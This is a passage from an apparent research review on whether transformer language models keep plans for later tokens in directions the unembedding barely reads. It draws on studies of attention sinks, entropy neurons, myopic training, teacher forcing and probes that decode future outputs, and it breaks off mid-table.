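
Another difficulty is that a language model uses the same weights at every position. The head that fetches a plan at t+2 also runs at t, where it could attend to its own position and fetch the plan too early. Even if only this head reads the plan's direction, its queries at t must differ from those at t+2 so that it attends to the plan only when the plan is needed.

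This is the closest of the three ways to the null-space account of motor cortex, but the plan takes effect differently. Kaufman and colleagues point out that synapses don't change radically within milliseconds, so the readout stays fixed and the activity has to move into output-potent directions. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) reports the same kind of shift in a robotic system that mimics motor cortex. In a transformer, the vector at position t never changes after the model has computed it. An attention head at a later position copies the plan, and the layers above that head convert it into a form the unembedding reads.

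**A later layer could subtract the plan before the unembedding.** The plan could then lie even in directions that the unembedding reads strongly. Attention at later positions could still use it, because heads in the middle layers read the residual stream as it was before the subtraction. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can write values to the residual stream, read them and delete them. The paper uses deletion to keep old results from interfering when a model runs the same layers repeatedly. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training produces them.

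The logit lens might detect this kind of plan in the middle layers, but it would wrongly suggest that the plan affects the current output. The derivatives don't have this problem because they include the effects of the later layers.

A transformer that used this method would let some layers read the plan before another layer erased it. In motor cortex, the cancelling happens in the readout itself. The transformer's method is more like the gate that holds the eyes still, because the signal would reach the output if nothing stopped it.

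A transformer could leave the plan at an earlier position, so that the residual stream at the current position doesn't have to contain it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how attention heads can recover information from an earlier token position many layers after the model wrote it there. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model could leave a representation of Austin at "Texas" and fetch it only at "is", when it has to predict the next word. In a longer sentence, many words could come between those two, and their streams wouldn't need to carry the representation either.

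The two conditions change slightly in this case because the vector h now belongs to an earlier position s. Changing h should leave the output at t the same but alter the output at t+k. The plan's direction may matter very little, since the plan stays out of the current output because no attention head at t retrieves it. A head that did retrieve it could make the same vector output-potent.

A transformer keeps the keys and values from every earlier position in its context, so a probe that reads only the current position could miss a plan that the model will use a few words later. Motor cortex has no obvious equivalent to these stored keys and values. Its neurons can't retrieve their activity from half a second ago, so the brain has to keep a plan active, or store it in another form, until the movement begins.

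## What do the directions that barely move the output carry?

A language model might keep information it needs over long stretches of text in the directions that the unembedding amplifies least, where the information would barely affect the next-token prediction. This idea is close to that of an output-null plan. Cancedda (2024) tested it on LLaMA-2 models in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, using the term "dark space" for the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. Some attention heads and feed-forward networks wrote mostly into the dark space, but what they wrote had little to do with later words.

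### Attention sinks

The weights an attention head assigns to tokens must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to attend to something. Many heads put the excess on the first token, usually a start-of-text marker. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In LLaMA-2 13B, Cancedda found that an early feed-forward network writes a very large vector into the first token's residual stream, almost entirely in dark directions. Heads with nothing useful to fetch attend to this vector, and what they copy from it interferes little with the prediction. The last few layers erase it. A trained model can therefore write a signal, use it and delete it before the unembedding, as a hidden plan might require.

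Cancedda then removed the dark part of the residual stream at every position, after one layer at a time, and measured the loss (how little probability the model gives the actual next token, on average) on 405 English prompts. In the early layers, removing just this 5% raised the loss sharply. To test whether the sink was responsible, Cancedda instead swapped the dark parts between texts. Every text starts with the same token, so the swap left the sink intact but scrambled the dark part at all later positions. The loss no longer rose sharply, but it did when Cancedda removed the dark part from the first token alone.

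This is evidence against the dark space carrying much long-range information in LLaMA-2. It is weaker evidence against the dark space occasionally holding a plan, because the loss is averaged over ordinary text, where few tokens may depend on a plan, and because later layers could write the information again after a swap that follows a single layer. Cancedda also found other tokens that attract a lot of attention and have unusually large dark parts, in directions different from the first token's, but could not establish what they do.

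*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examines why values as large as the sink's survive through so many layers. In three Llama models and one Qwen model, the researchers found five to ten coordinates of the residual stream with extreme values. Attention heads and feed-forward networks keep adding to these coordinates, but most of the matrices that read the stream respond to them unusually weakly. The matrices that compute attention keys are a partial exception, which is consistent with the signal serving to attract attention. A very large signal can therefore pass little information to later positions.

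### Confidence neurons

Stolfo and colleagues use the term "entropy neurons" for neurons that adjust a model's confidence through normalization, because entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. These neurons are in the last layer and have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, they write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

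To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured how much the loss changed, once with normalization working as usual and once with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale did not significantly change the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons. According to Xu, the scale accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B but only about 40% in Pythia.

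One of these neurons seems to keep GPT-2 Small from becoming overconfident. When a 100-token passage repeats, the model can copy the earlier text, and its predictions become very confident. During the repeat, capping the neuron at its average activity cut the entropy of the output distribution by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping that distribution much flatter. The neuron responds to attention heads that detect repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled those heads, its activity fell close to its level on the first reading.

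Similar signals appear in sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units called latents. Some latents, called "dense", are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these track real signals, though researchers had suspected they were a by-product of training the autoencoder. In the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, fewer than 1% of latents lined up noticeably with the ten weakest directions of the unembedding, but these made up 40% of the dense latents.

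Removing some of these latents changed the entropy of the output far more than removing random latents, and freezing the normalization scale greatly reduced this effect. Removing others barely changed the entropy. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these others track the attention sink, but did not establish this.

The confidence neurons and these latents are poor candidates for a plan because they change the present distribution and sit too late in the model for attention to carry them to later positions. Sun and colleagues found a separate group of dense latents, in the middle layers, that influence what a model goes on to write about. One pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such pairs often shifted the continuation toward the matching topic.

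### Using what the prompt says

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, tested what the dark space does at every token except the first, which they left unchanged. This kept the attention sink intact. They first tested copying, using 128 sequences that each consisted of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. Models usually predict the second half almost perfectly, because they can find where a token appeared before and retrieve the one that followed it.

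They then swapped the dark parts of the residual stream between sequences, at matching positions and across four consecutive layers at a time. The dark space has 205 of the 4,096 dimensions in both models they tested, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They rescaled every vector to its original length, so a change in length could not explain the result. On Qwen3-8B, swaps starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 brought copying accuracy close to zero. The drop was smaller on Llama.

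Any large enough disturbance would hurt copying, so Kuleshova and colleagues also disturbed directions from the middle of the spectrum. They chose the number of directions so that both disturbances raised the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text equally. Swapping the middle directions left most of Qwen's copying ability intact.

A second experiment used questions whose accompanying passage contradicts what the model already knows. One asks who played Crocodile Dundee and supplies a passage that credits Gyanendra of Nepal instead of Paul Hogan. Kuleshova and colleagues counted how often the model found the passage's answer more probable than its own. For comparison, they asked yes-or-no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. Because the prompts varied in length, they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of a single prompt instead of swapping them between prompts.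 They again ran a control in the middle of the spectrum, which on Qwen3-8B had to cover 2,648 directions to do as much general damage as 205 dark ones. The results for layers 20 to 23 were:

| Model and test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
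| Qwen3-8B, cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, celebrities (memory) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConflictQA (passage) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cities (memory) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, celebrities (memory) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

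On Qwen, shuffling the dark directions mostly destroyed the preference for the passage's answer and left factual recall almost unchanged. The control did nearly the reverse. Shuffling far fewer directions still lowered Qwen's NQ-Swap score, to 0.76 with the 32 weakest and to 0.37 with the 128 weakest. The effect on Llama was much weaker in these layers, but in layers 16 to 19 its NQ-Swap score fell to 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the control.

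The dark space doesn't seem to switch the models between the passage and memory, because as the passage's answer became less probable, the remembered answer and an unrelated but plausible one gained almost equally. Enlarging the dark part relative to the rest made both models follow the passage more often, though on Llama the benefit peaked at a modest enlargement and then declined. Shrinking it had the opposite effect. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that information in dark directions helps determine what the attention heads do, but they haven't traced the circuit.

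They turned the finding into a detector called DarkLens, which looks for answers that the source text doesn't support. For each token, it measures the fraction of the residual vector's length that lies in the dark space. A high fraction suggests that the model is relying on the source. DarkLens combines this fraction with a proxy for reliance on memory, which is how much the feed-forward networks change the favored tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 to 0.77 on long answers to questions, 0.65 to 0.71 on one-sentence summaries and 0.58 to 0.66 on news summaries. The same fraction calculated for middle or random directions performed close to chance. Because the fraction is a single number, it can't be used to identify which word a model is representing.

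Of all the work on this space, these experiments come closest to Cancedda's original idea. In most groups of layers, shuffling the dark directions raised the loss on ordinary text only slightly but ruined answers that depended on something the model had read earlier. However, that information concerned text already in the prompt, not words still to come. The shuffle also affected every position after the first at once, including the one about to produce the answer, so the experiments don't show that an early position stored something and a later position retrieved it.

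### Choosing between likely words

Xu found that changes in the dark directions alter the prediction more than changes of the same length in random subspaces do, although Kuleshova and colleagues describe the dark directions as ones that minimally affect the logits. Xu gave ten models 1,536 web documents each and took the final residual vector at the 128th token. Xu averaged the vectors from a third of the documents. In each of the other vectors, Xu replaced the part in the weakest 5% of directions with the corresponding part of the average, which removed only what was particular to that document.

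The changes in the weakest directions moved the logits only 9% to 29% as far as the random changes did, measured by squared distance. But their average effect on the predicted distribution was larger, for example 3.5 times as large in Qwen3-8B. They changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

The two measures disagree because they weight tokens differently. Write d for the change in the difference between two tokens' logits, p and q for the two tokens' probabilities, and V for the size of the vocabulary. Then, summing over every pair of tokens:

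squared logit distance = (1/V) × sum of d²

Fisher term = (1/2) × sum of p × q × d²

The Fisher term is the small-change approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written as a sum over pairs of tokens. In a large vocabulary, nearly all pairs are made up of tokens the model would never write at that point. These pairs count fully in the first sum but hardly at all in the Fisher term.

In the "cup" and "glass" example, raising one logit by a small amount e and lowering the other by e gives a squared logit distance of 2e² and a Fisher term of e²/2. The same change to two tokens that each have a one-in-a-million probability gives the same distance, but the Fisher term is about 500,000 times smaller.

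To see where in the spectrum the two measures diverge, Xu sorted all the singular directions into twenty bands. For each band, Xu divided the Fisher term by the squared logit distance, then divided that ratio by the same ratio for random changes. Xu calls the results the consequence spectrum. For a single direction, the singular value cancels out, so a small singular value can't by itself produce a high result. The results stayed within about a factor of two of random for most bands but rose steeply over the last few, to between 12 and 38 for the weakest.

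This appears to be because a singular value reflects the whole vocabulary. It is small when most tokens' unembedding vectors hardly differ along a direction, but the few tokens that fit a given sentence may still differ along it. Xu compared the vectors of the two most probable tokens in each document. If the difference between them pointed in a random direction, 5% of it (by squared length) would lie in the weakest band. Early in web documents, 18% to 28% of it did. Much of this is because common words differ along these directions, but the top two tokens differed there even more than other common words did.

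Xu also paired documents so that the second document's top prediction was the first's runner-up, then replaced the weakest part of the first document's vector with that of the second. The runner-up became the top prediction in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with 22% to 40% for random replacements of the same length. So these directions help to choose the next word at the end of the model.

*HARP* (2025) interprets the same part of the spectrum as a "reasoning subspace", arguing that the unembedding filters reasoning out of the final output. It formally defines this subspace as the directions with a singular value of zero, but Llama-3.1-8B has none, and in practice the method takes the weakest 5%. When Xu removed those from Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable token stayed the same in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. The unembedding doesn't filter these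 directions out, so there is little reason to assume that what they carry is hidden reasoning.

The effect of changing activity in the weakest directions varied widely between documents. In 32% to 53% of documents, depending on the model, it altered the prediction no more than random changes did. The most affected tenth of documents accounted for most of the extra loss. The effect was largest where the top two candidates for the next word differed along these directions and where the model was already fairly certain, so the same activity could have little effect in one sentence but determine the next word in another.

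Xu measured only the final residual vector, but a useful plan has to be in an earlier layer. Kuleshova and colleagues' results suggest that depth matters. Scrambling the dark directions in the last four layers badly damaged Llama's and Qwen's predictions on ordinary text, but scrambling them in the middle layers mostly didn't. In the last layer, dark directions made up 58% of the residual vector's length in Llama and 77% in Qwen, and contributed 25% and 11% of the logit vector's length. A plan in these directions would be most likely to leave the current output unchanged if it stayed in the middle layers and something removed it before the end.

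### No test for words still to come

No published study appears to have tested whether the effective null space holds information about words a model has not yet produced. The nearest evidence concerns the meanings of words already in its input. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) took pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as verb tense or language, and averaged the difference between their final-layer activations. In all 17 models tested, the resulting directions leaned toward those along which the unembedding varies little.

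To quantify this, they added up the unembedding's directions, from the most variable to the least, until they had captured half of each concept direction. On average, this required directions accounting for 93% of the unembedding's total variance, compared with 76% for a random direction. By another measure, concept directions leaned further toward the weak end than random ones in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. The weak end in this study is much broader than the bottom 5%, but the result makes it more plausible that a representation of a planned word could lie there.

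Other researchers have looked for future words without singling out these directions. Ma and Rui locate plans by token position and layer. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a linear map that uses Gemma's residual stream to predict a token beyond the next one. It compares the subspace this map reads with the directions of individual sparse-autoencoder latents. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) divides the stream by how directly each part points toward the token the model is about to predict. This differs from a division based on singular values, because a part that points away from that token can still strongly affect the logits of others.

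A direct test could combine these methods by training one probe to predict a later word from only the dark part of a middle-layer vector, and another to predict it from the same number of random directions. If the first probe did better, researchers could swap the dark part at a single position and check whether the current output distribution or the later word changed. Cancedda's original swaps don't settle the question, because they also gave little sign that the dark space helps models use their context. Kuleshova and colleagues later showed that it does, using tasks that depended on context.

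## Why would next-token training produce information for later tokens?

Training adjusts a language model's weights to lower its average loss over whole texts. The loss at each position is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it doesn't depend directly on tokens further ahead. Preparing for those tokens can still lower the average loss, because what the model computes at one position can affect its predictions at later ones.

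### One gradient, two parts

The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The model uses the same weights at every position, so it helps to imagine a separate copy for each one. Leaving out the averaging, the gradient for the copy at position t is:

gradient of the loss at t + gradients of the losses at t+1, t+2 and so on

Adding this up over all positions gives the full gradient. Losses at positions before t don't appear because those positions cannot attend to t. The second part reaches position t only through attention, since the training text is fixed. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts "prediction" and "state".

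In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model predicts "is" at "Texas" and "Austin" at "is". If finding the capital at "Texas" would lower the loss on "Austin", training pushes the model to find it there, even though the capital doesn't help predict "is".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations for why activations carry information about later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at position t for use in later predictions, even if it doesn't help with the current one. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to help with later ones too. In a recipe, for example, a representation of baking helps predict the next word and also makes "oven" easier to predict three sentences later.

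To tell the two apart, they trained models without the second part of the gradient, which they call myopic training. A myopic model still attends to earlier positions and learns to use the information there, but the losses at later positions can't influence what earlier positions learn to compute. Myopic training can therefore produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching. The myopia gap, the difference between a myopic model's loss and an ordinary model's, measures how much pre-caching helps.

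The gap between ordinary and myopic training was very large on their task of summing sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. One layer can't easily compute ten sines at once, but the task is simple if each position has already computed its own. When the model had to output the sum at 30% of positions, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. When it had to output the sum at 1% of positions, about 90% of the sines were never used, but ordinary training still did far better (0.096 against 1.10).

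Multiplication also seems to require pre-caching. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, a model the size of GPT-2 Small got 99% right after ordinary training and 26% after myopic training. Padding the numbers with zeros improved the ordinary model and hurt the myopic one. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so any useful work the ordinary model does at that position must help it predict later tokens.

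The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 Small on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | What it reads from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own activations, which later losses helped to shape | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own activations, which later losses did not shape | 3.40 |
| Myopic, with borrowed past | The ordinary model's activations | 3.26 |
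| No context | Nothing | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model typically gave the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic model did. The myopic model still got 94% of the benefit of having context. The third model could use all its computation to predict the next token while reading activations from the ordinary model, yet it did only 0.02 better than the ordinary model. So preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. The passages were too short for the experiment to detect preparation over longer distances.

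Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues further trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between the ordinary and myopic versions grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. Because these models had already been trained normally, the myopic versions may have kept some of the pre-caching they had learned, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

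Monea and colleagues tested whether predicting the next token competes with storing information for later ones. They inserted an extra position after every token and made the prediction there, which left the token's own position free to store information. Later positions could read the prediction positions only within a short window. In models of 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this change lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068. A control that had the extra position but used it for both jobs also improved, so much of the gain came from the extra computation. Separating the jobs lowered the loss by about a further 0.02 at every size. This result counts against a pure breadcrumbs account, because separation should bring no benefit if the features that help now are exactly those that help later.

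Not all pre-caching is planning. For example, a model might record at each token which token came just before it, so that a later layer can find repeated passages. This record helps with later predictions but contains no information about what the model will write.

### Where a feature comes from

There is also a third possible origin. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn point out that a computation the model learned for one position also runs at others, where it may be useless, because all positions share the same weights. For any feature at a given position and layer, they divide the gradient into three components:

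- **Direct:** the effect of the feature on the loss at its own position.
- **Pre-cached:** its effect on later losses, through attention.
- **Shared:** everything that bypasses the feature at that position but changes the weights that produce it.

To measure them, Rofin and colleagues first train a model and use a probe to find the feature's direction. They then repeat the training with the same random seed and data order. At each step they calculate how far each component moves the feature toward its value in the finished model, then add up the results over the run.

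They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but probes can still partly recover what is on them. For these squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero. The pre-cached influence was positive, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 3.05, and the shared influence appeared larger, with an interval of 2.93 to 9.91. Much of the information about these squares was therefore probably a side effect of shared weights rather than preparation for later moves.

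In tiny models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a far larger gap than in GPT-2. This may be partly because the researchers cut the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe a version that blocks this too, which makes it harder for the model to learn to use information from earlier tokens. The models and texts also differed. Probes for grammatical features did about equally well on myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

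Retraining a large model this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B they estimated the balance from the finished model. They removed one sparse-autoencoder latent at a token and measured how much the predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the present prediction

They show that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training. Latents with very high or very low Q values were unusually likely to concern code and other formal text.

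They then compared the latents with the directions read by their linear maps, which predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. At every distance, latents with a high Q, whose effects come later, lined up less well with these directions than latents with a low Q, which shape the immediate prediction. This favors breadcrumbs as the explanation for ordinary text. If activations predicted later tokens because the model had worked them out in advance, the maps should have relied most on the high-Q latents.

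This test could still have missed occasional plans. The maps predicted existing text, which the model's own plans can't influence, and a plan that matters in one sentence out of a thousand would barely affect a map fitted to average text. A pre-cached latent, such as one that tracks open brackets in code, can also be important without predicting any particular token.

### Teacher forcing

The loss on later tokens can encourage a model to prepare for them only if they are hard to predict without preparation. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that standard training often removes this difficulty. It uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct previous tokens instead of its own output. Those correct tokens can reveal the part of the answer that required planning.

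Their test is a graph with several arms extending from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the center to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires tracing the arm back from the goal. But during training, the model is given the correct first step when it predicts the second, so it can find each later node by looking up one connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

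Once the model has learned the cheat, the loss on the later nodes falls to almost nothing and no longer trains the model to plan. Only the loss on the first node still does, and it doesn't fall unless the model gets every step of the method right. If the method had five steps with ten candidate operations each, the model would have to find one combination among 100,000.

Transformers and Mamba, a different architecture, chose the correct arm no more often than chance. When the researchers gave the models a random first node, they nearly always followed its arm to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the reversed path, which needs no planning, greatly improved accuracy. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects stories, where an author has to settle a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they did not test this.

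Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes how general the failure is. Small changes, such as hiding some of the correct previous nodes or replacing them with random ones, made the task learnable with teacher forcing. Predicting a node two or three steps after a hidden one is an easier version of the original problem, so the model can build up to the full search. Frydenlund concludes that models fail to learn the original task because it offers no such intermediate problems. Even with the changes, larger graphs remained difficult.

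Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the cheat by asking only for the first node. A small transformer learned to look ahead by up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which they could only test with examples in the prompt, managed seven. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, but training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed, so models seem to be limited partly by difficulty discovering the method, not only by difficulty carrying it out. When models could write out their reasoning, they learned to handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

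These experiments test how much a model can work out before its next token, and are weaker evidence about whether it stores the result for later. The graph results also probably overstate how much teacher forcing discourages planning in ordinary text, because ordinary text contains many intermediate problems of the kind Frydenlund describes.

### Reinforcement learning

After next-token training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own text and receives a reward for the result. This could strengthen the pressure to plan, because preparing for a particular ending can bring that ending about, and the reward then reinforces the early tokens that led to it. In next-token training, the text already exists, so the model's preparation cannot change the later tokens.

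Policy gradient, the basic reinforcement learning method, raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, and it can be close to ordinary next-token training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, the loss is identical to the next-token loss on the model's own correct answers. Only the training text changes, so the gradient has the same two parts as before and each prediction still uses the tokens already written. Wang and colleagues attribute the method's advantage to exploration, which lets the model find correct paths missing from its original data.

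The experiments used a one-layer transformer to find paths in graphs. Attention in a one-layer model can read only the input tokens, not anything the model has computed from them, so the results can't show whether reinforcement learning increases hidden preparation.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Linear probes predicted the RLHF version's upcoming tokens more accurately. This could indicate more planning, but its text was also more predictable. In text written by the RLHF models the paper compared, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, versus well below 0.7 for the base models. The base model's activations even predicted the RLHF version's later tokens better than the RLHF version's activations predicted the base model's. Maar and colleagues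 found that instruction-tuned models rhyme better than their base versions, but better rhymes don't show that a model plans them earlier.

Other work doesn't settle the hypothesis either. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers to tell whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Next-token training alone failed when long demonstrations were scarce, and adding reinforcement learning helped. But long demonstrations put intermediate work into the text, so this may be a gain in visible reasoning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies or mostly makes existing ones more frequent. A more direct test would measure Q in the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using text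 the model wrote.

Some representations of goals emerge without reinforcement learning. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained to predict goal-directed behavior. The data did not label the subgoals, but probes on the deeper layers identified them about half the time.

### What each explanation predicts about geometry

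The loss at t depends on the activations only through the logits at t, so a small change in an output-null direction doesn't affect it. The first part of the gradient therefore doesn't train the model to write anything in that direction, so breadcrumbs should lie in output-potent directions. Anything useful in an output-null direction must come from later losses or from shared weights.

Pre-cached information can lie in output-potent or output-null directions. If it lies in an output-potent direction and makes the current prediction worse, the loss at t trains the model to move it or cancel it in a later layer. Training should therefore favor output-null storage where there is room for it. The sine task fits this prediction, since the stored sines did not interfere with the answer. In the model of goal-directed behavior, probes for subgoals did worse near the output layer, which would also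 fit if the model kept that information away from its output.

The breadcrumbs prediction holds only on average, because a feature that training created because it usually helps may have no effect on a particular prediction. The "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen found represent a word the model has yet to write, but they also count as breadcrumbs because they raise the probability of "an" and so lower the loss immediately. The breadcrumbs explanation is therefore compatible with planning, and conflicts only with the idea that training creates plans that never help with the current token.

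Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training could make models safer or easier to interpret, because everything a model computed would serve its next prediction. Such training would not reward output-null plans, though shared weights could still leave unused information in output-null directions. The myopia gap grows with model size in the Pythia models, which suggests that myopic training would hurt the performance of larger models more.

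## Can later outputs be read from present activations?

Much of the evidence that language models look ahead comes from decoding. Researchers try to predict something a model has yet to write, such as the next few words, the length of its answer or the topic of the next paragraph, from activations it has already computed. They often succeed, but interpreting these results is harder.

### The next few tokens

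After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J writes "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether the residual stream at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New". A linear map from a middle-layer vector predicted the token after the next one about 25% of the time. They then had GPT-J itself decode the vector. They gave it a prompt made of ten trained vectors instead of words, replaced the activation at the last position with the one from "in", and ran the remaining layers. This raised the accuracy to 48%, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other.

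The test was fairly lenient. It covered only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. It also supplied the tokens in between, so GPT-J already had "New" in its input when it predicted "York". Accuracy ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. Accuracy was slightly lower on long names than on text in general, so long names do not explain the result.

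Later tokens were easiest to decode from the middle layers, and the next token from the last layer. GPT-J may discard or cancel information about later tokens before it produces an output, or the decoder may have been worse at extracting it from the late layers.

On ordinary text, activations seem to hold information about only the next few tokens. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on three models to predict later tokens, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead, probes on every layer of every model did not clearly do better than guessing the most common tokens.

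Some later words are much easier to decode. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies a version of the Future Lens probe at the point where a model outputs either "a" or "an". In late layers, the word after the article was among the probe's top five predictions about 90% of the time, far more often than for matched random tokens. But the later word determines the article here, so this is a poor place to look for information that doesn't affect the current output.

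The training objective also affects how much can be read. *LightMTP* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained to predict several tokens at once. Linear probes on the last layer found more information about the next few tokens in the multi-token models, but these models were often worse at predicting the immediate next token. In a design from Meta, the advantage was largest two to five tokens ahead and became a disadvantage from twelve tokens on. Later positions can't read the last layer, so a probe there might find a copy of a plan but can't show where the model would retrieve it from.

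### Properties of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict six properties of a model's entire response from its activations on the prompt. These were the response's length, the number of steps in a math solution, the animal a story would introduce, the option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether it would judge a statement accurately.

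Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. For each task they tried every layer of the model and eleven probe sizes, chose the best combination on one part of the data and tested it on another. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The table gives the range of rank correlations between predicted and actual values, where 1 means the probe put all responses in the right order.

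| Property | Models | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Chat | 0.80–0.85 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Length | Base | 0.41–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Reasoning steps | Chat | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Reasoning steps | Base | 0.63–0.84 | 0.50–0.66 |

For the other four properties, the probes predicted which of two, four or five equally common categories applied, and they did better than chance on all four. Dong and colleagues tested two properties, length and choice of animal, at several model sizes, and the probes did better on larger models within each family.

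Dong and colleagues recognized that the first token can reveal the answer. If a model answers some questions in French and others in English, a probe could predict "oui" or "yes" just by detecting the language. They therefore asked models to explain before answering, and discarded responses that named the animal in the first two words or began with the chosen option.

These precautions don't rule out the simpler possibility that the prompt itself predicts the response. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a complicated math problem takes more steps than an easy one. A probe that detects hard questions can predict wrong answers even when the model has no plan to give them. Dong and colleagues compared their classification probes only with random guessing. A more demanding baseline would be a predictor trained on the same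 examples but given only the text of the prompt.

The data may also have made the task easier. Dong and colleagues added examples cut off a few tokens before the animal, the answer or the end of the response to both the training and test sets. If the reported scores include these examples, they overstate how much one can read from the prompt alone. The same examples could explain why the probes did well at the beginning and end of a response but worse in the middle, since the probes may have worked best near the positions they were trained on. Dong and colleagues instead interpret this pattern as a sign that models first outline a response, then write locally and finally return to the outline.

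### The topic of the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an upcoming paragraph from the activations at the line break before it. They used two methods on Llama 3.2 3B. In the first, they copied every layer's activations at the break into a run with an otherwise blank prompt and let the model write. In the second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a summary vector, which a separate model turned into text.

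For comparison, they gave the model a blank prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. The results were:

| What the decoder had | Similarity to the real paragraph | Same or related field |
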